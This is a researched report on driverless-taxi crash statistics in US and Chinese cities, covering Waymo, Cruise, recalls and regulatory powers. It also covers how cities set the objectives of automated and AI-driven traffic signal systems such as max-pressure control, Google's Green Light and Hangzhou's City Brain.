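Waymo also corrects for human crashes that were never reported to police, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of injury crashes. This raises the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. If the adjustment consists of dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate was about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those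 comparisons.

A confidence interval shows how much of the difference between driverless and human crash rates could be due to chance. For a count of *k* crashes, a rough 95% interval is *k* ± 2√*k*, as long as *k* isn't very small. Nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the driverless fleet's smaller count, because human drivers have so many crashes that their rate is almost exact.

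### Waymo's results up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company reports that, compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 82% fewer that injured anyone. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

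The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. These are the injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
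| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes avoided. About half of those that remain are rear-end collisions, where the outcome often depends on the driver behind.

The reduction in injury crashes varies between cities mostly because human drivers' crash rates vary. Waymo's cars have between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in every city, while the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. A city with unusually safe streets should expect a smaller reduction than the headline figure.

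The results have barely changed as the fleet has grown. Three months earlier, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%. This is reassuring about expansion, but the totals combine results from every version of the software since the service began, so a recent decline in performance could take a while to show.

Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed articles, most recently in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They also release the underlying crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can redo the calculation, but the company has an obvious interest in the result.

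### An independent check

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, and settled disagreements by discussion. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

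The rest is division. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 police-reported crashes.

Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate is 68% lower. By the rough formula above, the count of 64 crashes could have been anywhere between 48 and 80 by chance, so the reduction is probably between 61% and 76%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. In 2020 the institute estimated that driverless cars might prevent only a third of crashes if they took the same risks as people. The new result suggests that Waymo's cars take fewer risks than people do.

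The results vary widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers at the four-city average would have had two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly.

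The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. The institute counted all police-reportable crashes there, not just those with injuries. It took its human mileage from the whole urbanised area and did not give dense districts extra weight, as Waymo did. Including quieter suburbs in the baseline would make Waymo's city driving look worse. That probably explains part of the gap between 35% and 90%, but nobody has shown how much.

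Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. The study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% against drivers of the latest cars, which have better safety equipment, so newer vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

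### Objections to the safety figures

IIHS found that drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, which is evidence against the common suspicion that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other people to hit them. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Rear-end crashes still make up a large share of Waymo's total because other types have fallen further.

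Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. The review relies on Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes, but it is difficult to blame the Waymo for the 24 in which it was hit from behind while waiting.

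A better objection to comparing injury rates is that a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has no one inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint on every US operator that reports to NHTSA, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the study's most severe group of crashes, 28% of crashes with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

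Waymo replies that an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer on the risk per mile, but it doesn't settle the risk per trip. If 40% of the fleet's miles were empty, a reduction of 82% per mile would be about 70% per mile with a passenger on board (0.18 ÷ 0.6 = 0.3). Human taxis also drive around empty, so taxi drivers would be the fairest baseline, but Waymo says no public data on them cover enough outcomes.

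The baseline is again an average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right comparison for a city where driverless taxis would replace a typical mix of drivers, but it is too easy a test if they would mostly replace sober professionals. Waymo has compared its software in simulations with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always attentive, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover on real streets, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

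Whether driverless taxis reduce injuries overall also depends on which trips they replace. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes overall, and considers that unrealistic. At 18% of the human injury rate, the fleet could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it removed before injuries rose. But a taxi ride that replaces a bus trip removes no driving, so even a very safe car adds some risk.

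A city should also ask whether its streets resemble those in the data. None of Waymo's established cities gets much snow. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the institute's includes freeways.

### Other fleets in the United States and China

No one can calculate a comparable rate for most other operators, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns, but neither company published enough mileage to turn those counts into rates.

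Jang tried to avoid this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. Two differences appeared under every definition tested: driverless cars had smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes where one vehicle turns across another's path. The method can include every operator, but it can't show whether any of them is safe, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often. Jang also used a language model to classify the crashes. Its classifications matched the federal coding of crash type only 74% of the time, although Jang checked whether such errors could explain the two differences.

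When Jang left Waymo out, the remaining driverless cars still seemed less likely than human drivers to be the one that hit the car in front. But there were very few crashes, so the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from never to almost half as likely. A city considering another company's proposal can't rely on Waymo's record. It has to require mileage reporting, or persuade whoever grants the permit to require it.

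The same applies to Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, which run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where NHTSA's order doesn't apply. Comparing them with human drivers would require their driverless mileage, a full list of crashes, and police records from the same streets. The number of completed rides, or a statement that no serious accident has occurred, can't replace these data.

### Why deaths are so hard to compare

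People care most about deaths, and deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

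The human rate has changed since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 in 2022, and NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was 1.20. At 1.20, the distance falls to about 250 million miles. Waymo passed that in 2026, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. *Data*, a report on the Tucson.com news site, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the road, where another driver hit him and drove off.

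Each death pushes up the bound. For Waymo's 271.3 million miles:

| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 525 million |

Based on two deaths, the best single estimate of Waymo's death rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate. But the data are also consistent with a rate nearly twice the human one. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for them.

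The test is also somewhat biased against the fleet. It counts every death in any crash involving a Waymo car, while the national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from city streets. A better baseline would count vehicles in fatal crashes on the same streets.

It takes far longer to establish *how much* safer a fleet is. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² is 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, so at that pace it would need more than forty years, during which its software would change many times.

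In the meantime, data on serious injuries are the best substitute for data on deaths. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least 85%. A fleet that prevented so many serious injuries is unlikely to have caused more deaths than human drivers would have, though a rare fault that tends to be fatal could produce that result.

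More people have died since Waymo's June data cut-off. In August 2026, a car hit a man in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). City officials need to know both the mileage and the sequence of events to interpret such a headline.

### Harm that crash rates miss

In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it. According to Understanding AI, an SUV then tried to pass and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

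The account mentions no contact with the Waymo. If there was none, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out, because it counts only vehicles that someone or something hit. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the rule isn't deceptive. But it misses crashes that a vehicle causes by stopping in a bad place without being hit itself, and driverless cars may stop in bad places more often than people do.

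San Francisco's firefighters complained that driverless cars got in their way. By August 2023 their department had logged more than 50 such incidents that year, including cars stopping in front of engines or driving towards hoses. In one case firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to make it stop. Human drivers block fire engines too, and without a similar log for them nobody can say which group is worse per mile. Still, a crew can shout at a human driver to move. A few minutes' delay at a fire might also lead to a death that crash rates don't include.

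#### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and worsened the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

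Suppose that 20 employees answer requests for help from driverless cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, with 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last has to wait another 15 minutes. The numbers are invented, but they show why remote help can work well for years and then fail throughout a city within minutes. A council should ask how many requests the staff can handle in a blackout, an earthquake or a flood, when it most needs clear streets.

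#### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around one. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district then documented 19 cases in that city, including one in which a student was still in the road. No one was hurt, so the injury figures include none of these incidents.

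Waymo said that software updates completed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In December it filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant a compulsory software correction. Yet on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026.

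Every car had the same fault, so this is an example of correlated error on real streets. It also weakens the argument that software is easier to correct than people. Waymo could send the update to every car within weeks, but that doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

#### Floods, roadworks and hand signals

In April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed down but did not stop before driving into a flooded road in Texas. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that the company restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and then recalled 3,791 of them. Few car makers could limit a risk that quickly. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because some had driven into closed freeway construction zones, at least 13 times according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*.

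Two more recalls came on 19 November 2026. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision and concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. In all of these situations, the normal rules of the road don't apply and a person uses common sense. Such failures have seldom hurt anyone so far, but the crash record can't show how the cars will behave in an unusual situation that hasn't yet come up.

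Judging a single crash is difficult even with good data. In January 2026 a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* raises the question of whether a careful human driver would already have been going more slowly near a school with a blocked view. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened inquiries.

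### What Cruise left out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies' reports of their own crashes, and the Cruise collision shows how such reporting can go wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

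A human driver started the accident, and many people might have failed to avoid the first impact, but few would then have driven on. When Cruise staff met state officials the next day, they didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play all of it, that a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings, and that staff had not pointed out what officials might have missed. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

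The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. A crash table lists the whole event as one injury crash with a pedestrian, and the entry would be the same if Cruise had been candid.

Less dramatic distortions are probably more common. In 26 of the crashes Jang examined, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read the company's written description gave the same answer in only 7 of them, even though Jang had instructed it to go by the contact alone. The IIHS researchers may have avoided this mistake because they read such descriptions themselves, but they were working from the same descriptions. A regulator should be able to get the full video and sensor records of any injury crash without depending on the company's summary.

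### Who can let the vehicles in

San Francisco was able to ban delivery robots from its pavements and then admit them under its own permits, but it has no such power over driverless taxis. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in one.

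City and state officials clashed in August 2023 over a request from Cruise and Waymo to charge fares for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City transport officials and the fire chief objected because driverless cars had blocked fire engines, and they wanted a slower expansion with more data. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the request by 3 votes to 1, and the city asked it to reconsider. Less than two months after the vote, a Cruise car dragged a woman, and the state's DMV took the company's driverless cars off the road.

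Both sides had a reasonable case. Taxis cross city boundaries, and a company can't easily design a car to follow different rules in every suburb. State agencies can also hire specialists whom a small city couldn't afford. But the city runs the fire engines and buses, so it sees problems first and pays for many of them. The injury figures since then support the commission's view that Waymo, at least, was safe enough to expand. They don't address the fire chief's complaint, which wasn't about injury crashes.

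Austin's position is even weaker, because Texas law has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. The school district could document violations but couldn't force Waymo to take its cars off the roads. When the district asked the company to do so while buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., Waymo refused, according to SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?*.

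New York City has kept more control. A company that wants to test there needs a permit from the city's own transport department. In August 2025 the department allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a trained specialist behind the wheel. State law still required a driver, so the city couldn't have allowed taxis without one, but it could set the number of cars, the area and the terms before any cars arrived.

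States can also take back part of what they have granted. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and that the company then stopped using freeways across the country. A city without that power can still log the date of each incident in which a driverless car blocks a fire engine, stalls or ignores a school bus, and count human drivers' offences in the same way. It would then have the baseline that San Francisco's fire department lacked in 2023.

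## Setting the objective for traffic signals and city-wide control

Cities decide who waits at a red light, whereas they never made the driving decisions that pass to a taxi company's software. They have given much of the work of controlling signals to machines for decades, usually without controversy. The machines now work out more for themselves, so more depends on the objective that people give them.

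### From timetables to adaptive signals

A timetabled signal repeats a timing plan that an engineer prepared from past traffic counts. An actuated signal extends a green light while a detector registers approaching vehicles. An adaptive system keeps revising its timing plan.

*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces how traffic signal control systems developed. Two early systems, SCOOT and SCATS, collect detector readings from a whole network and send new timings back to each intersection. Others, such as OPAC and RHODES, forecast arriving traffic and plan for it. These designs need more computing and communication as the network grows, a central fault can disrupt coordination across much of a city, and long forecasts are unreliable. Researchers therefore developed controllers that set the lights at an intersection using only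 the queues around it.

### The max-pressure rule

The best-known local method is max-pressure. Tassiulas and Ephremides devised it in 1992 to choose which links in a radio network should transmit, and traffic researchers adapted it about twenty years later.

A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as all the traffic going north and south. For each movement, the controller takes the number of vehicles waiting and subtracts the number queuing on the road they would enter. It multiplies the difference by the movement's flow capacity, which is how many vehicles can cross in a given time on green. It then adds up the results for the phase:

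pressure = sum of [flow capacity × (upstream queue − downstream queue)]

The controller gives the green to the phase with the highest pressure, then recalculates a few seconds later. If drivers leave the next road in several directions, the controller weights the queue for each direction by the share of drivers who take it.

Suppose every movement has the same capacity, so the controller can ignore capacity. North-south has 20 vehicles waiting and 15 beyond the intersection, which gives a pressure of 5. East-west has 12 waiting and 2 beyond, which gives a pressure of 10. East-west gets the green even though fewer vehicles are waiting there, because the road ahead of them has far fewer vehicles on it.

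Subtracting the queue ahead also makes it possible to prove that the rule works. The proof measures congestion by the sum of the squared queue lengths, so one long queue counts for more than several short ones with the same total. Moving one vehicle north-south changes the queues from 20 and 15 to 19 and 16, lowering the sum from 625 to 617. Moving one east-west changes 12 and 2 to 11 and 3, lowering the sum from 148 to 130. The max-pressure rule gives the green light to east-west because the drop is larger. The engineer Pravin Varaiya showed in 2013 that if any way of timing the lights can stop queues from growing without limit, this rule can too, without a forecast of demand.

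The proof assumes that roads can hold any number of vehicles, that each turn has its own queue, and that the share of drivers who turn doesn't vary with conditions. Real roads fill up, and one blocked driver can hold up everyone behind. Changing the lights also wastes time. In Al Asif and colleagues' simulation, each change took five seconds of yellow and red. They found no agreed way to handle such details, so two cities could both install "max-pressure" and get signals that behave quite differently.

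The guarantee also covers only the average total queue. A driver on a side street could wait a very long time while the queue on the main road kept refilling. Some versions of the rule prevent this by giving every phase a turn within a maximum time.

### Who counts at a traffic light

East-west got the green in the example because the controller counted vehicles. Suppose one of the 20 vehicles waiting to go north or south is a bus carrying 40 people, and every car carries one person. If the controller counts people, north-south has 19 + 40 − 15 = 44 and east-west still has 10, so north-south gets the green. Any bus carrying more than six people would change the result.

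Pedestrians can also change the result. Suppose no bus is waiting, but six people want to cross the east-west road, which they can do while north-south traffic has a green light. If each person counts as much as a vehicle, north-south has a pressure of 11 and gets the green. The city could instead give the green to whoever has waited longest. If the first east-west driver has waited 70 seconds and the first north-south driver 40, east-west again gets the green.

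| What the controller counts | North-south | East-west | Who gets the green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 5 | 10 | East-west |
| People in vehicles, with a full bus | 44 | 10 | North-south |
| Vehicles and people on foot | 11 | 10 | North-south |
| Longest wait, in seconds | 40 | 70 | East-west |

A controller could carry out any of these rules perfectly, but traffic data can't show which one is right. The choice depends on whether a bus passenger's time matters as much as a driver's, and on how long a city may keep one person waiting to benefit many others. Residents can reasonably disagree about both, so the objective is a public decision and should stay with people who answer to the public, even when the signals are automated. If the council doesn't set an objective, the controller will use the supplier's default settings.

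Engineers might object that councillors know little about signals and could cause gridlock by meddling. They would be partly right, because even a simple preference is easy to write down badly. If the controller counted people on both sides of the intersection, a full bus that had just crossed would add 40 to the queue ahead, and the controller would hold back the traffic behind it even though the bus takes up the space of only a few cars. A better rule would count people in the queue waiting to cross, but vehicles in the queue ahead. Councillors can decide whose delay matters and set a maximum wait, and leave engineers to turn those decisions into a formula.

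A signal also can't easily detect how many people are on a bus. A city could use average passenger numbers or give each type of vehicle a fixed weight. Al Asif and colleagues list a 2025 design that weights vehicles by category, though its designers had tested it only in simulation.

### Signals that learn from a reward

Under max-pressure, engineers write the rule that picks the green light, whereas with reinforcement learning they write a reward that scores the results of different timings. A program tries many timings in a simulated street and gradually settles on whatever scores best. People still choose the objective, but they may find it harder to explain why a particular light changed, because an engineer can recalculate a pressure of 10 by hand but not the output of a large trained network.

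A traffic signal system's priorities can depend heavily on a few numbers. The reward in *GuideLight* (2024) gives a weight of +1 to green-light utilisation, the share of green time in which vehicles actually pass, and −1 to imbalance in how the greens are used. On the first measure, green time with no passing vehicles is wasted, even if the light stays green so that an older person can finish crossing alongside the empty lane. A city that bought such a system would need to see those weights, and might want to add one for pedestrians.

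*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares a controller trained for one intersection with well-tuned actuated signals, which are a demanding baseline. The controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, but it was tested entirely in simulation. The paper cautions that earlier studies often simplified the signals and seldom tested whether a trained controller still performs well when demand changes.

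Learning systems can also serve pedestrians if their designers include them. *DeCoR* (2026) describes a program that chose the positions of crossings along a street and the timing of their signals. In simulation, people reached their destinations sooner on average with the program's four crossings than with the real street's seven, and no pedestrian came into conflict with a vehicle. Some people's trips could still take longer, such as those of someone who lives beside a crossing that the program left out.

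### Results on real streets

Pittsburgh's Surtrac is probably the best-known American trial. The controller at each intersection times its green lights for the vehicles it detects, then sends neighbouring controllers a forecast of the traffic heading their way. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers who developed the system installed it at nine intersections in 2012, compared journeys before and after, and reported that travel times fell by about a quarter.

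#### Google's Green Light

Google's Green Light project hands over much less control. It uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to apply them, so it belongs at level 1 on Geray's scale of human control. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that applying a recommendation can take as little as five minutes. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes an early test at five intersections in Seattle, where engineers also decided whether to apply the recommendations.

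Early numbers in Google Research's *Green Light* indicate "a potential for up to" 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions, though neither figure is an average. The better evidence comes from Boston, which had retimed 114 intersections by May 2025 and asked INRIX, a traffic analytics company, to evaluate the changes. According to City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, delay fell by an average of 13.5% at newly retimed intersections and unnecessary stops fell by 20%. The best intersection had 24% less delay.

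These gains came from very small changes. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) cites seven extra seconds of green at one light and three at another. It also mistakenly describes the 13.5% as a reduction in traffic, when the city measured delay, not the number of cars.

INRIX's figure is more independent than most because the company doesn't make Green Light, although it was the city's partner. A bigger weakness is that Boston chose intersections with bad congestion. Some would probably have improved anyway, since unusually bad congestion tends to return towards normal. Comparing them with equally congested intersections that the city left alone would show how much of the gain came from the new timings.

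#### Shanghai and Beijing

Giving one direction more green time means taking it from another. In April 2025 an AI system in Shanghai lengthened the east-west green at one intersection and shortened the south-north green. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) reports that average speed rose by 14.4% and stops per vehicle fell by 10.6%, even though traffic had grown by 3.3%. These are the city's own figures for a single intersection, and they average the drivers who gained with those who lost. If 900 drivers each save 10 seconds and 300 each lose 20, the average driver saves 2.5 seconds, but a quarter of drivers are worse off.

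Beijing's Tongzhou district has connected its traffic signals into one adaptive network. Zhang, An and colleagues, in *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, describe three modes. When traffic is light, each intersection adjusts its own timing. As traffic builds up, the system creates "green waves" that let drivers pass three or four intersections after one stop. At peak times, it coordinates signals across the whole district and diverts traffic at the edges. Some of the benefit inside the district may therefore come from making traffic worse for drivers and residents just outside it.

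The reported gains are a 15.6% rise in average speed and a 32.5% fall in average travel time on main roads. These figures don't describe the same journeys, since a 15.6% rise in speed would shorten a fixed journey by only about 13%. Perhaps the main roads improved much more than the rest. The case study doesn't give the dates it compares or the number of intersections, and it reports no control group. Two of its four lead authors work for Beijing city bodies. The case study acknowledges that the system needs to respond more flexibly to special situations. A summary of the case, ITU's *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, adds that human oversight is still necessary.

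#### Academic trials and pedestrians

Academic trials of max-pressure have produced more modest results. Al Asif and colleagues describe a field trial in which a version that uses travel times instead of queues cut travel time by 4% compared with an optimised timetable. Another team tried a related method at seven intersections in India and Indonesia and generally found shorter delays than with fixed timings. These researchers were testing their own designs, so even these trials aren't fully independent. But the 4% is informative because the new system was compared with a good timetable. Almost any new system will beat a plan that nobody has updated for ten years, but so would ordinary retiming by an engineer using a new traffic count. Boston's engineers carried out 81 such retimings in one financial year alongside the Green Light changes.

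None of the gains reported for Boston, Shanghai or Tongzhou measures how long pedestrians waited. When a street gets seven more seconds of green, pedestrians wait up to seven seconds longer to cross it, unless the engineers compensate elsewhere. Green Light's data come from driving, so they wouldn't show a crowd waiting at the kerb. A city can fill this gap cheaply by timing pedestrians' waits before and after a change and publishing them beside the drivers' results.

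### Hangzhou's City Brain

The city of Hangzhou and Alibaba started City Brain in 2016 to reduce congestion, and it became the model for similar platforms in hundreds of Chinese cities.

#### What the platform controls

In its early years, City Brain controlled the traffic lights at 128 intersections, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. That would put it at level 2 or higher on Geray's scale, depending on whether police officers were watching and could step in. It could also clear a path for emergency vehicles. In an October 2018 test described by Li (2018) in *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'*, an ambulance drove seven kilometres through 21 sets of lights in about 14 minutes instead of nearly half an hour.

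The platform then spread beyond traffic. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* reports that version 2.0, launched in September 2018, could cover 420 square kilometres, and that the system had expanded into healthcare, tourism, environmental protection and policing. The city also proposed a standard that would define which institutions were responsible for what. Jiang (2020) reports that companies could use City Brain to pass government rent subsidies on to their employees in two seconds, down from about ten working days. This faster processing doesn't mean that the software decided who deserved a subsidy.

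*Urban management in authoritarian China*, a chapter by Lin and Wang in a 2026 book from ANU Press, describes how the platform works. City departments upload their data to a central bureau, programmers turn it into information for a particular purpose, and teams of officials from several departments use the results. Much of the output is information for a person, such as where to send traffic police, but some of it takes effect without an official. Cameras can trigger a call to the emergency services after a crash, and during the pandemic a passenger whose travel card showed a high risk of infection couldn't board a bus.

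Programmers can't start until a department tells them what problem to solve. For rush-hour congestion, they wrote a program that calculated the flow and speed of traffic on main roads. The calculation left out side streets and pavements.

#### The evidence for its gains

Kazinform reports that average speed rose 15.3% on the roads with the 128 intersections. *Tech savvy Hangzhou tries out new City Brain*, China Services Info's reprint of the article about the ambulance, reports more than 60 field tests in one district, which saved an average of seven minutes per emergency mission. These figures come from the city and its police. They could well be true, since a series of green lights ought to help an ambulance, but the tests didn't measure the delay to everyone else.

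The most impressive claim is that Hangzhou fell far down the ranking of China's most congested cities. According to China Services Info, it dropped from the top three in 2015 to 48th within a year of the project's launch in April 2016. According to Li's article in the *Beijing Review*, it dropped from fifth in 2016 to 57th in 2018. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the improvement happened within a few months. A ranking is also a poor measure of success, because a city can move down the list when traffic elsewhere gets worse.

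The figure of 150,000 has changed meaning in retelling. Min Wanli gave it as the number of officers it would take to watch City Brain's video. Lin and Wang, citing *People's Daily*, give it as the number of traffic police Hangzhou needed on duty every day before City Brain. Min's version is far more plausible, and the other makes it look as though the platform replaced an enormous workforce.

Even an accurate before-and-after figure for City Brain may include gains that came from something else, such as a new subway line. *Subways and Road Congestion*, by Gu, Jiang and colleagues, found that rush-hour speeds on roads near 45 new subway lines in Chinese cities rose by about 4% in the first year. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change on the affected roads with the change on others over the same period. If speeds rose from 20 to 23 km/h on roads with City Brain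 signals and from 20 to 22 km/h on similar roads without them, this method would attribute only 1 km/h to the signals, a gain of 5% rather than 15%.

Guo and Leong (2025), in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, also found that traffic efficiency improved in the pilot corridors. This supports the claim of improvement on those roads, but it is much weaker evidence for the city as a whole, because traffic may have moved elsewhere or other streets may have lost green time.

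#### What officials do with the information

Lin and Wang interviewed ten local officials and three scholars between 2020 and 2022, mostly about Hangzhou. They found that officials used City Brain's information selectively. Annual appraisals reward officials for keeping order, so they concentrated on policing and disease control and paid less attention to residents' everyday needs. Policing and disease control had their own special teams, while one general team handled schools, jobs, utilities and welfare.

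There were exceptions. If the electricity use of an older person living alone dropped sharply, the platform alerted social workers, who could visit. The researchers suspect that fear of protests over a neglected death was part of the motive. They interviewed few people and didn't track which alerts officials acted on, so the study can't show how often alerts were ignored. But it gives good reason to think that better information doesn't change officials' goals. The objective set in the software may matter less than the criteria used to appraise the person who reads the results.

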